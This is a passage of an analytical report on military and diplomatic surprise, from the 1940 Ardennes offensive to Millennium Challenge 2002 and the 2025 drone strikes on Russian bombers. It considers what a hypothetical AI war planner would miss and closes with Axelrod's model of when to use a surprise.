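General Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, objected to the Breda variant. According to Shuster, he warned that the main German attack might come in the centre and that the plan would leave his reserves far to the north. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question. In April Gamelin learned that the Dutch did not intend to hold the line the variant depended on, but he kept the plan.

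### How the German plan changed

General Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the German army group opposite the Ardennes, wanted the main attack to go through those hills. Another army group would invade the Netherlands and northern Belgium in enough strength to draw the best Allied armies forward. Meanwhile, the tanks would cross the Ardennes and the Meuse, then drive to the Channel behind those armies and cut them off. Heinz Guderian, Germany's leading tank commander, had assured Manstein that tanks could get through the Ardennes. Hitler found the earlier plans too predictable and adopted Manstein's idea in February 1940.

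On 10 January a German staff officer carrying the earlier invasion plans crash-landed near Mechelen in Belgium, and the Belgians recovered the papers almost intact. They gave the Allies only a summary, which Allied intelligence officers did not believe. The papers were genuine, but they soon went out of date. Because the Belgians believed them and read them as describing an encirclement of Liège, they later mistook German activity at the edge of the Ardennes for one arm of that encirclement. A planner that learned from these documents would have had accurate information about an attack that Germany then decided not to make.

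The final plan involved deception, because the northern attack was partly a feint. The surprise of 1940 is therefore not a pure case of induced novelty, which doesn't require giving the enemy a false impression. Jacobsen and colleagues call the deception unintended, because the northern attack looked like what the French already expected.

### From the Ardennes to Sedan

Seven of Germany's ten tank divisions went through the Ardennes. Five belonged to a single group under General von Kleist, and three of those, under Guderian, headed for Sedan.

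- **10 May.** The Germans attacked, and the Allied armies set off for the Dyle and Breda as planned.
- **11 May.** French reconnaissance aircraft reported large motorised and armoured forces in the Ardennes, with bridging equipment.
- **12 May.** Guderian's tanks reached Sedan in the afternoon, and the French withdrew across the Meuse.
- **13 May.** German infantry crossed the river under heavy air support, and engineers began to bridge it.
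- **14 May.** French counterattacks at Sedan started late and failed.

The Germans reached the Channel on 20 May, trapping the armies that had advanced into Belgium. Ships evacuated 338,226 Allied soldiers from Dunkirk, but the soldiers left their heavy equipment behind.

The defences at Sedan were poor. The 55th Infantry Division, which held the sector, consisted mainly of reservists over 30. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an extract from Frieser's history of the campaign, describes a gap of about 1.5 km without bunkers, where the Germans made their main crossing. The division had laid almost none of the 422 mines it had received. Manstein later said that "we attacked the enemy's weakest point", and ordinary military methods would have had a good chance of success there.

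### Was any of it new?

The route was old. German troops had won their greatest victory of the 1870 war at Sedan, and on 26 August 1914 the German Fourth Army built its first bridge over the Meuse at almost the same spot that Guderian used. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart visited the Ardennes in 1928 and reported that they were much easier to cross than people claimed.

French officers had considered such an attack too. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was to command the Second Army in wartime, held exercises in the sector that showed that the Ardennes front was indefensible. According to Benoît Lemay's biography of Manstein, Prételat's forecast of how long the Germans would need to break through was three hours off the time they took in 1940. That accuracy may owe something to luck, and it depends on whether the count ends when the Germans reached the river or when they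 crossed it the next day. His main finding, that the French could not rely on the terrain, doesn't require the forecast to be that accurate. Other officers accused him of pessimism.

Others gave warnings closer to the event:

- Gamelin himself told his allies on 6 October 1939 that he had considered a German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes. Shuster finds no sign of this possibility in the decisive talks that November.
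- Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament, visited Sedan in March 1940 and called its defences rudimentary. General Huntziger, by then in command of the Second Army, answered that nothing there was urgent.
- At the end of April, an intelligence officer at French headquarters studied a German invasion with its main effort at Sedan. Marty (2021), in *Le desastre de Mai 1940*, recalls concluding that several armoured divisions could be on the Meuse, ready to attack, within 48 hours.

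Marty wrote his letter long after the war to support the intelligence services in a dispute over who was to blame, so he may remember his own part too favorably. He says he passed his study to an artillery officer in the operations branch, who concluded that the Germans would need several weeks to bring up enough guns to break the French position. Marty barely managed to add the words "subject to technical surprise" to the report.

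Those missing weeks are the best candidate for something new in 1940. In the First World War, an army that wanted to break a defended line first had to bring up large numbers of guns and shells. At Sedan the Germans had only about 141 guns to the French 174, but roughly 1,470 aircraft supported them, and dive bombers did much of the bombardment that artillery used to do. Anyone judging by the number of guns would have thought the Germans were not ready to attack.

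Each part of this method was familiar. Britain and France had introduced tanks in the First World War, and in 1933 France was the first country to form an armoured division. The Polish campaign of September 1939 had also shown what German tanks and aircraft could do together. The speed at which they could move together was less familiar, and even the Germans had been unsure of it. In one map exercise they allowed nine days for crossing the Ardennes, and Guderian estimated four, but he reached Sedan in under three.

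In learning theory terms, a familiar input now led to a different outcome. The French knew about tanks in the Ardennes but were wrong about what would happen next and how soon.

### Other explanations of the defeat

France's slow command could have lost the campaign even with a better forecast. French doctrine favoured the "methodical battle", in which senior officers controlled events closely from the rear, while German doctrine encouraged junior commanders to act on their own. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes one delay north of Sedan, where German troops first crossed the Meuse before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard nothing until 7 the next morning, and the army commander did not grasp how serious the crossing was until the evening. Many generals also expected the German advance to stall, because breakthroughs always had in the First World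 War.

The historian Ernest May puts more weight on how both sides used intelligence. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, a review of his book, French intelligence collected reports of German troop movements, but nobody was responsible for combining them. By January there were 57 German divisions opposite Belgium and Luxembourg, compared with 20 to 25 in November. Gamelin took this for preparations against the French troops near Saarbrücken and withdrew those troops. Repeated false alarms over the winter made each new warning less credible. German intelligence used the same alarms to watch how the Allies reacted, and studied in detail how slowly French orders moved. *Strange Victory*, a review in *America*, reports May's estimate that orders took 48 hours to go from headquarters to action in the field. If the campaign was lost between 10 and 14 May, as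 May argues, the French had time for about two rounds of orders.

Shuster's criticism of the plan is compatible with these explanations. A plan that covers only one enemy move is most dangerous for an army that takes days to improvise a new plan. With a faster command, France might have survived a bad plan. In 1914, for instance, the French began with an equally disastrous strategy but had time to correct it.

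Numbers also explain part of the result. France had more combat aircraft than Germany overall, but only a quarter of them were in operational units on the Western Front. French fighter units flew an average of 0.9 sorties a day, while the Germans flew four. At Sedan, about 60,000 Germans faced 20,000 French. Germany had a large advantage at the decisive point, even though the overall totals make its victory look miraculous.

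Finally, the Germans took an enormous risk and had some luck. Their columns jammed the Ardennes roads for days, an ideal target for bombers. Georges's headquarters ordered aircraft to concentrate on the Sedan area, but the local commander ignored the order and sent two thirds of his air support to Belgium. *L'entraînement de l'armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »* (Gué, 2019), a French army study, adds that on the afternoon of 14 May battalions of French heavy tanks stood ready to attack Guderian's weakly defended left flank but never received the order. Gué thinks the Germans could have failed, and probably would have if the French had used their forces more sensibly. Many German generals had opposed the plan because of that risk.

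Nobody knows the true odds of Manstein's plan, and its success in 1940 is not enough to show that they were good. A gamble that would succeed three times in ten still looks like genius if it is tried once and works.

### How well 1940 fits the five conditions

French planning depended only partly on past experience. Memories of 1914 and 1918 shaped what Gamelin expected, including how he thought breakthroughs would end. But he would have sent troops into Belgium anyway, because he wanted Belgian divisions and a battlefield outside France, and much of his information was recent.

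Most of the German attack was within French experience. Only the speed of the combined method came close to being new, and the Germans had shown that in Poland eight months earlier.

It is much clearer that the French decided badly. They sent their most useful reserve to the far end of the line and were slow to change their plans when reconnaissance showed armoured columns in the Ardennes. Prételat's and Marty's conclusions suggest that a competent staff could have made better decisions with what was known at the time.

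Germany also probably did better than it would have by ordinary means. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Victory* notes that the French expected and were prepared for a battle in central Belgium, so the earlier German plan would have run into the best Allied troops. A novel attack is usually unfamiliar to the attacker too, but this one surprised the French partly because the Germans had practised it. They rehearsed the crossing on the Moselle, a similar river in Germany, until every man in one leading regiment could handle a rubber boat like an engineer.

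The Germans certainly made their gains before the French could adapt. Gué points out that in early June, French units on the Somme and the Aisne resisted tanks and dive bombers effectively with much the same weapons as in May. They had learned within about three weeks, but by then the Allies had lost their best armies.

On this reading, France's defeat in 1940 is strong evidence that a fast, concentrated attack can win before the defender adapts, but much weaker evidence that the attack must be one the defender has never seen.

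### What would a trained planner have missed?

Suppose the French had owned an AI war planner trained on every military record from 1914 to 1939. It would probably have listed the Ardennes as a possible route, since German armies had used it in 1914. It would have been weaker at estimating the time needed to cross the Meuse, because the records from four years of the Western Front would have led it to expect that an attack on a defended river line takes weeks to prepare. Poland was only one campaign, against a weaker army, so it would hardly have changed the estimate of a planner that gave every battle equal weight.

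Would it have kept the Seventh Army in reserve? The percentages below are France's chances of holding out, invented only to show how the decision works.

| French choice | Main attack in Belgium | Ardennes, Meuse crossed in days | Ardennes, Meuse crossed in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Seventh Army to Breda | 85% | 20% | 82% |
| Keep it in reserve | 80% | 60% | 85% |

If the planner considers only an attack in Belgium, as Gamelin in effect did, it sends the army to Breda and gains five percentage points. If it also considers a fast crossing in the Ardennes, keeping the army in reserve becomes the better choice once it puts the chance of that crossing above one in nine, or about 11%. A planner that put the chance at 5% would still send the army to Breda, even though it had compared both enemy options correctly.

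But the probability of an enemy's move depends partly on the defender's own plans. The Germans looked for the weakest part of the front, so guarding the Ardennes lightly made that route more attractive. A planner that assumes the enemy will pick the worst case for France compares 20% with 60% and keeps the reserve.

Even this cautious planner fails if it assumes the wrong crossing speed. If it is sure that a crossing would take weeks, it leaves out the middle column. Its worst case is then 82% with the army at Breda and 80% with the army in reserve, so it sends the army north. A simulator built on the artillery needs of 1918 would have confirmed this choice in all of a million battles. To find the mistake, someone would have had to ask what happens if the crossing takes three days instead of three weeks, which was the point Marty and the artilleryman disputed.

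Keeping the reserve would not have guaranteed a French victory either. Shuster believes a prepared alternative plan could have changed the outcome greatly, but the heavy tanks were already close to Sedan on 14 May and were waiting for orders. An AI planner that can propose a counterattack in seconds gains little if the order then takes two days to arrive.

### Unimagined, or judged unlikely?

New evidence can lead people to assign a higher probability to an event they have imagined and dismissed, but not to one that never occurred to them. This distinction is unclear in some accounts of 1940. *The Sedan sector in detail* suggests that Gamelin could not imagine the Germans gambling on an attack through the Ardennes, yet he had mentioned such an attack to his allies seven months earlier.

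The attack of 1940 belongs to the second kind. Prételat had tested it, Georges had raised the danger of an attack in the centre, and Taittinger had named the town. The French underestimated its probability, and much of that error seems to come from overestimating how long the Germans would need to cross the Meuse. If the crossing took weeks, an attack at Sedan would be a poor choice for the Germans, and therefore unlikely. It would also be fairly harmless, because the French would have time to bring troops back from the north. Few people therefore had a reason to check the estimate.

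## What have new weapons, tactics and political moves achieved in other conflicts?

France's defeat in 1940 is a poor test of novelty because so much of the German attack was familiar. Other conflicts offer better tests. For each, it helps to ask what was new, who found it new, how much the attacker gained and how quickly the other side adapted. We can learn more from the second use of a surprise than from the first, because it is no longer new and any remaining advantage must have another source.

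### Gas, tanks and the atomic bomb

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 160 tons of chlorine, according to the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015). The wind carried the gas into the French lines, and the defenders fled. History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915* puts the resulting gap at 8,000 yards (about 7 km). The Germans advanced only about 3 km through it.

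The Germans had no reserves ready to go further. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* explains that the German command had considered a major breakthrough inconceivable. An EBSCO reference article adds that reserves meant for the offensive went to the Russian front while the army waited for suitable weather. The attackers also had almost as little experience of a successful gas attack as the defenders, and their infantry walked into the gap in primitive respirators, looking for traps.

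The defenders found a partial remedy within two days. Chlorine dissolves in water, so a wet cloth over the mouth gives some protection. History of War credits such cloths with helping Canadian troops fight off a second gas attack on 24 April. That slightly overstates the defenders' success, since the village of St Julien fell that day, but the line did not collapse as it had on the 22nd. Allied troops had proper masks by July, according to HuffPost's *This Week in World War I, April 18-24, 1915*.

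Tanks, by contrast, achieved more once they were less new. Britain first used them on the Somme in September 1916. Roughly a third of its 50 or so tanks broke down or got stuck before the attack began, and the advance was 2 or 3 km. At Cambrai in November 1917, 14 months after the Germans first faced tanks, more than 370 fighting tanks advanced up to 8 km in a day. The surprise at Cambrai came largely from the artillery, whose crews had learned to aim without the days of practice fire that usually gave an attack away.

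The British gains at Cambrai didn't last either. The British lost 179 tanks on the first day to enemy fire, breakdowns and ditches, and had too few fresh troops to keep going. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked and recovered most of the ground. Early gas attacks and early tanks both opened holes in a front, but neither let an army advance through them before the enemy could close them.

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a new weapon with a decisive effect. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's declaration of war on Japan on 8 August contributed to the surrender, but hardly anyone doubts that the bomb mattered a great deal.

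Surprise probably added to the deaths from the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, where the authorities had sounded the all-clear and many people were outdoors. The bombing of Nagasaki three days later is a rough test of how much the weapon depended on being new. By then the Japanese government knew what a single bomber could do, but it still had no defence. Troops facing chlorine gas had found a partial defence, wet cloths, in less than three days. If Japan had known every detail of the bomb a year earlier, it could have moved more people out of its cities, but it could not have stopped the attacks.

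When Germany's V-2 rocket first hit London in September 1944, it was at least as strange as the atomic bomb, and no defence could stop it in flight. Yet some 3,000 V-2s, each carrying about a tonne of explosive, failed to change the course of the war. Both weapons were new and unstoppable, so the bomb's power made the difference. An AI planner that knew about a weapon that powerful in advance might find no good option except to negotiate.

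The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). Only the timing was a surprise, since everyone knew that a second country would eventually build one.

### Serbian radars that stayed off

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Chadwick and colleagues, who also devised Scenario Zero, say Serbian forces surprised the alliance in three ways. The troops were more steadfast and better equipped than expected. Their missiles and guns forced NATO pilots to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. Their missile crews also controlled their radar emissions.

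Serbian air-defence crews usually needed radar to aim their missiles, but NATO aircraft carried weapons that home in on a radar's signal. The crews therefore kept their radars off most of the time, switched them on briefly and moved often. North Vietnamese and Iraqi crews had done similar things, so the method was not new to air forces, and an AI planner would have found it in the records. The planner would have had more trouble predicting how patiently the Serbs would stick to it, since a crew that keeps its radar off also gives up most of its chances to shoot.

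The Serbs shot down two piloted aircraft, including an F-117 stealth aircraft, in about 38,000 NATO flights. Much of their air defence survived, so NATO had to keep flying high and escorting its bombers until the campaign ended. This made the bombing slower and less accurate, but Serbia still withdrew from Kosovo in June.

### A fleet sunk in a wargame

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American experiment that combined live troops with computer simulation. It comes closer than the other cases to a contest between an inventive opponent and a formal planning system. The Blue side represented American forces in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side as a rogue commander in a country on the Persian Gulf.

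Blue's main planning tool was the operational net assessment, a database on the enemy's politics, economy, society, culture and armed forces. Officers looked for links between these and tried to work out which actions would break up the enemy's ability to fight. The assessment was not an AI planner. General Kernan, who ran the command responsible, said in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) that people had built it by hand and that the software for predictive analysis did not exist yet.

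Part of Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public only in 2024. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and airfield towers used flashing lights instead of radio. Blue then issued an ultimatum with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, without success. The United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, so he concluded that he had to strike first.

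Red attacked with aircraft, ships and missiles together. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that Red launched some of its attacks from commercial ships and defeated the naval force in ten minutes. Published counts of the ships lost range from 16, in OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, to 19, in an article on the national security site War on the Rocks.

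Blue already had much of the information it needed to foresee Red's attack. It had an assessment, dated 15 July, that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable American ship with several kinds of weapon almost simultaneously. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue didn't react. The database also described Van Riper's unusual way of giving orders, yet Blue's staff still assumed he would switch to mobile and satellite phones once they had destroyed his other communications. At Nellis in 2025, AI tools made better use of a long briefing than people under stress did, so a modern AI planner might well have connected these facts. It would still have had to take seriously the possibility that the weaker side would start the war.

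Kernan gave a good reason for caution about the result. The live ships had to use narrow lanes near the coast, and the simulation automatically moved their computer counterparts to the same place, within easy reach of Red. In a real war, the Navy would have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' automatic defences because these kept firing at simulated airliners. Other errors favoured Blue, which fired 67 more naval interceptors than it could have owned by 2007. A retired naval officer later re-examined the ship losses after discovering that Blue's missiles could not hit air-launched ones in the simulation. Removing every hit by an air-launched missile saved only one ship, a cruiser. But he corrected for only that fault and left the fleet near the coast.

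The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper said they based this on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff without going through Van Riper. Controllers told Red's air defence units to turn on their radars and absorb Blue's attacks, and later had Red troops surrender two of four disputed islands. Kernan defended this by saying the exercise was an experiment with live troops and a tight schedule. His transport aircraft, for instance, were available for only 36 hours.

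That defence is reasonable on scheduling grounds, but the exercise still left a misleading record. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes an Air Force general who said that stealth aircraft had broken open Red's air defences. An AI planner trained on the official results would learn that stealth aircraft beat such defences and that a surprise attack on a fleet sinks four minor ships. Both lessons would depend a good deal on what the controllers did. A rival might then surprise the planner with an attack that the planner's own side had already suffered in a simulation.

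### Drones launched inside Russia

Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that Ukraine used 117 drones. The attack took a year and a half to prepare, according to *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025).

Estimates of the damage differ widely, partly because some count only destroyed aircraft:

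- American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10, as a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed* says.
- Liang counts 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95 strategic bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft.
- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 hit in drone footage.
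- The analysts at Janes confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged.
- Ukraine claimed 41.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a drone destroyed a bomber at Soltsy, in north-west Russia, in August 2023, Russia moved the other bombers there to Olenegorsk, in the far north. The extra distance seemed to make them safer from drones launched in or near Ukraine. But in 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks near the bases, so distance did not protect the bombers. The attack destroyed four Tu-95s at Olenegorsk, and the other confirmed bomber losses were at Belaya, in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from the front.

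A planner that drew a circle around Ukraine to show the reach of each type of drone would have made the same mistake, even with perfect range figures. It would have needed to account for where a drone can take off, which depends on trucks and border controls.

Liang cites an estimate that 52 Tu-95s were in service before the attack, so Russia lost about one in seven. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95, so this part of the gain is permanent, unlike the ground gained at Ypres or Cambrai. The effect on the war was smaller. RUSI's *Ukraine is quietly destroying Russia's irreplaceable bombers* (2026) describes Tu-95s carrying out intensive missile raids on Ukraine for four and a half years, which extends well past the attack. The Insider notes that the Tu-22M3s had launched very few of their missiles since February 2025, so losing four of them can't have reduced the raids much.

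Russia spread out its bombers after the attack, and Kristensen and colleagues now see most of the Tu-95s at a base in the Far East. Russia took longer to build shelters. In June 2026, about a year after the attack, Brombach (2026) reported in *Nå skal russiske bombefly beskyttes mot droneangrep* that construction was under way at a key bomber base. Satellite images in RFE/RL's *The Coverup* show new shelters at other air bases by the autumn.

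Ukraine also took a risk that is hard to estimate. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and these bombers can carry such weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that such attacks within a local conventional war won't provoke a nuclear response, but one case is weak evidence for so firm a conclusion.

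### Two political surprises

On 23 August 1939, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact and secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Each had spent years calling the other its worst enemy. The shock was greatest in Japan, which had joined Germany in the Anti-Comintern Pact of 1936, was discussing a closer alliance, and was losing a border battle against the Soviet army that week. The Japanese cabinet resigned on 28 August, and the outgoing prime minister called events in Europe complicated and inexplicable.

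The pact gave Hitler most of what he wanted. Germany could invade Poland without fighting the Soviet Union, and the pact lasted 22 months, until he broke it. He had also hoped it would frighten Britain into abandoning Poland, but Britain signed an alliance with Poland two days after the pact was signed and declared war on 3 September. Japan's response to the pact also hurt Germany. Japan signed its own neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941 and stayed out when Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, though it had other reasons for this as well.

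On 9 November 1977, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his parliament that he was willing to address Israel's parliament in Jerusalem. He landed in Israel ten days later. Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly warned that the visit might be a cover for an attack. His suspicion was wrong, but it was reasonable because Egypt had attacked Israel by surprise only four years before.

A peace treaty followed in March 1979, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered the whole Sinai peninsula, which it had failed to do by force. Israel gained peace with its strongest neighbour. Sadat needed the Israelis to believe him, not to make a bad decision. The surprise helped because he risked more by it than he would have by sending an ordinary diplomatic note. The other Arab governments suspended Egypt from the Arab League, and Egyptian extremists killed Sadat in 1981.

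A rival facing an AI war planner would seek a different kind of success. A planner that treats every conflict as a contest over a fixed prize could miss such an offer or, like Gur, interpret it as a trick.

### Why aims can be harder to foresee than weapons

*The Diplomacy of Surprise* (Handel, 1981) examines how diplomatic surprise differs from military surprise, using Hitler, Nixon and Sadat as its main examples. One difference is that a new weapon leaves more evidence than a diplomatic move, because people have to design, test and manufacture it and train others to use it. The American atomic project employed over 100,000 people, and Soviet spies learned useful information about it, although Japan did not. Before the gas attack at Ypres, a German deserter told the French about the gas cylinders and showed them his mask.

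A handful of people can arrange a new alliance in perhaps a few weeks. In 1939, Germany's foreign minister flew to Moscow and signed the Nazi-Soviet pact on the day he arrived. Spies may also have nothing to discover until very late, because the leader hasn't decided yet.

Past behaviour can mislead a planner more about a government's aims than about its weapons, since new missiles follow the same physics as old ones. Before Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in 1939, almost everything the two governments had published about each other suggested that they wouldn't. An AI planner trained on more of that text would have become more confident in the wrong prediction.

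Alliances, on the other hand, are easy to list. The seven great powers of 1939 could form only 21 pairs, so any planner could have considered them all. There were also hints of the Nazi-Soviet pact, such as Stalin's dismissal in May of his foreign minister, the leading Soviet advocate of cooperation with the West. Sadat had hinted at peace for years. A former Israeli intelligence officer writes in The Cairo Review (2023) that before the 1973 war Israel's leaders ignored or belittled his peace feelers. People had thought of both moves and judged them too unlikely to plan for, as the French did with an attack through the Ardennes. A machine that lists every pairing must still estimate which ones have more than a 1% chance.

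### How the cases compare

| Case | What was new | To whom | Gain | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, 1915 | Lethal gas on a large scale | Allied troops, and mostly the Germans too | A 7 km gap and a 3 km advance | Wet cloths in two days, masks by July |
| Tanks, 1916–17 | Armoured vehicles, later in large numbers | German infantry | 2–3 km at first, up to 8 km at Cambrai | Counterattack ten days after Cambrai |
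| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power | Japan | Surrender in nine days, partly for other reasons | No defence, Soviet bomb after four years |
| Serbian air defence, 1999 | Unusual radar discipline | NATO planners | Two aircraft, a slower bombing campaign | NATO flew high throughout |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | First strike by the weaker side | Blue's staff | 16–19 ships, cut to 4 by the controllers | Controllers overrode Red |
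| Drone strike, 2025 | Launch from inside Russia | Russian base defences | 10–15 aircraft destroyed, others damaged | Bombers moved, shelters after about a year |
| Nazi–Soviet pact, 1939 | Agreement between declared enemies | Japan, Britain and France | 22 months without a Soviet front | British alliance with Poland in two days |
| Sadat's visit, 1977 | An Egyptian president in Jerusalem | Israel | Return of Sinai by 1982 | Peace treaty in 16 months |

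How quickly defenders adapted depended heavily on what the remedy required. Anyone could wet a cloth for protection against gas, but sheltering a fleet of large bombers takes money and months, even when the threat is obvious. An AI planner could help defenders understand a surprise sooner, but they would still have to build the shelters.

### The surprises nobody remembers

The eight cases are a biased sample because all of them are famous. Suppose armies try 100 new weapons and tactics, 20 of them work, and historians write about 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures. A reader would find 26 cases and see a success rate of 69%, when the true rate is 20%. A language model that learned about war from the same books would also overestimate the success rate, as would a rival who relied on them to decide whether to try something new.

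Some definitions of surprise build in this bias. Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic only if it is highly disruptive and warrants a major response. That suits their purpose of warning governments about dangerous surprises, but it excludes surprises that had little effect. Handel's three leaders likewise all made historically important moves.

Other attempts at surprise fail before any attack takes place. If a defender notices the preparations and the attacker calls off the plan, there may be no event to study. Both kinds of missing case make surprise look more reliable than it is. They also make intelligence services look less effective than they are, since often nothing happens when they succeed.

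A fairer method would be to choose the cases before looking at how they ended, for example by taking every new weapon that one army introduced in one war. In the First World War, Germany tried lethal gas, modern flamethrowers, airship raids on London and a gun that could shell Paris from about 120 km away. Some helped in particular battles, but Germany lost the war. The Paris gun, perhaps the most astonishing of them, killed about 250 people and had no noticeable effect on the front.

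## What does a surprise cost the side that uses it, and when is it worth using?

Even a surprise that works takes money, training time and forces that could have been used elsewhere. It also tends to be less effective the second time, so a rival that has one must decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important moment.

### What the attacker gives up

The most basic drawback of surprise is that it reduces the attacker's fighting power. Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the strategist Edward Luttwak's work, explains that an army achieves surprise by choosing a harder way to attack, such as moving at night or taking a bad road. Suppose an army could get ten battalions to the battle by a good road but only six by a mountain track. The track is the better choice only if six battalions would achieve more against an unprepared defender than ten would against a prepared one.

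A new method may also fail. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo whose secret magnetic exploder was supposed to set it off beneath a ship's keel, where the hull had no armour. *H-008-3*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2017), reports that the Navy had never fired a production version at a real target before the war. The torpedoes ran about 3 metres too deep, the magnetic exploder often went off early, and the contact exploder was most likely to fail when the torpedo hit at a right angle. By the time tests proved the depth fault in 1942, submarines in the Pacific had fired over 800 torpedoes, a year's production. In April 1943 one submarine fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range and lightly damaged one.

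Cox blames the lack of tests on the price and scarcity of torpedoes. Secrecy probably contributed too, since the Navy did not print the exploder's manual and kept it in a safe.

Secrecy probably did more harm to the mitrailleuse, a French gun with 25 barrels. France built it in the late 1860s and hid the test guns in tents for fear of spies. When war with Prussia began in 1870, about 190 were ready for use, and few officers understood them. Crews handled them like artillery and fired from so far away that they often couldn't see where the bullets landed. The gun could be effective when used well. At Gravelotte, one battery found the range quickly and devastated the Prussian infantry.

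The attacker's own AI planner has no more experience of an unprecedented situation than the enemy's does, unless it has trained in a simulator that includes the new weapon. But if nobody has tested the weapon properly, the simulator's figures for it are guesses.

Testing and practice reduce these drawbacks but may reveal the secret. Japan took that risk with its Type 93 torpedo, which could travel up to 22 nautical miles (about 40 km), while American ships typically fired theirs from within five. The Japanese navy tested it extensively against target ships and trained hard for night attacks. In 1940 an informant described the torpedo to the American naval attaché in Tokyo. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it didn't believe Japan could build a better torpedo than America's. According to Cox, Type 93s later sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, often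 when the crews thought they were out of range. An AI planner that relied on the Bureau for its weapon data would also have underestimated the torpedo.

Using a surprise also teaches the enemy how to copy it. By 1942 both Britain and Germany knew that strips of metal foil, now called chaff, could fill a radar screen with false echoes. Each waited over a year to use it, partly for fear that the other would then use it too. Britain first used chaff in July 1943, in raids on Hamburg that killed tens of thousands of people, and lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night. The Germans then began sending night fighters to where the chaff was thickest, and they dropped their own version in October. Chaff works by deception, so it isn't strictly induced novelty, but the decision about when to use it is the same.

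### Use it now or save it?

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk a means of surprise and when it should save it for a more important event. His examples included double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. He illustrated the problem with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can cash in only one roll, for $3 a point. Cashing in the first roll nets $7 on average, while waiting for a 3 or higher nets $8.25. Waiting for a 6 takes six rolls on average, so the player pays an average of $21 to win $18.

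Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this idea to attacks that exploit hidden flaws in an enemy's computers. Their model uses five quantities:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the surprise would gain if its holder used it now. The holder knows the present stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use it.
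- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the surprise will still work next period if the holder does not use it now.
- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next period although the holder has used it now.
- The discount factor, *w*, is what a gain of one point next period is worth today.

If the holder uses the surprise, it gets the gain now and keeps a surprise worth *wSV* on average. If it waits, it keeps one worth *wPV*. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities and solving for the value *V* gives

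V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any one period, and G(T) is the average gain when the holder uses the surprise.

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. A surprise has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4. If the holder uses it on a 3 or higher, the holder acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 4/6 × 0.36 = 0.52. The value is 3 ÷ 0.52 = 5.77, and no other threshold does better. Using the surprise on any roll would be worth 5.47 and waiting for a 6 would be worth 2.94, so in this example being too patient loses much more value than not being patient enough.

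Using the surprise lowers its chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.4, which reduces the holder's expected future gain by *w(P − S)V* = 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08 points. A roll of 2 is worth slightly less than that, so the best threshold is 3.

### What changes when the target learns

Axelrod and Iliev wrote about cyber weapons, and this report extends their model to AI planners. In both cases, the target has a weakness that its owner may find and repair, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet. The table keeps the same die and discount factor.

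| Target | Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
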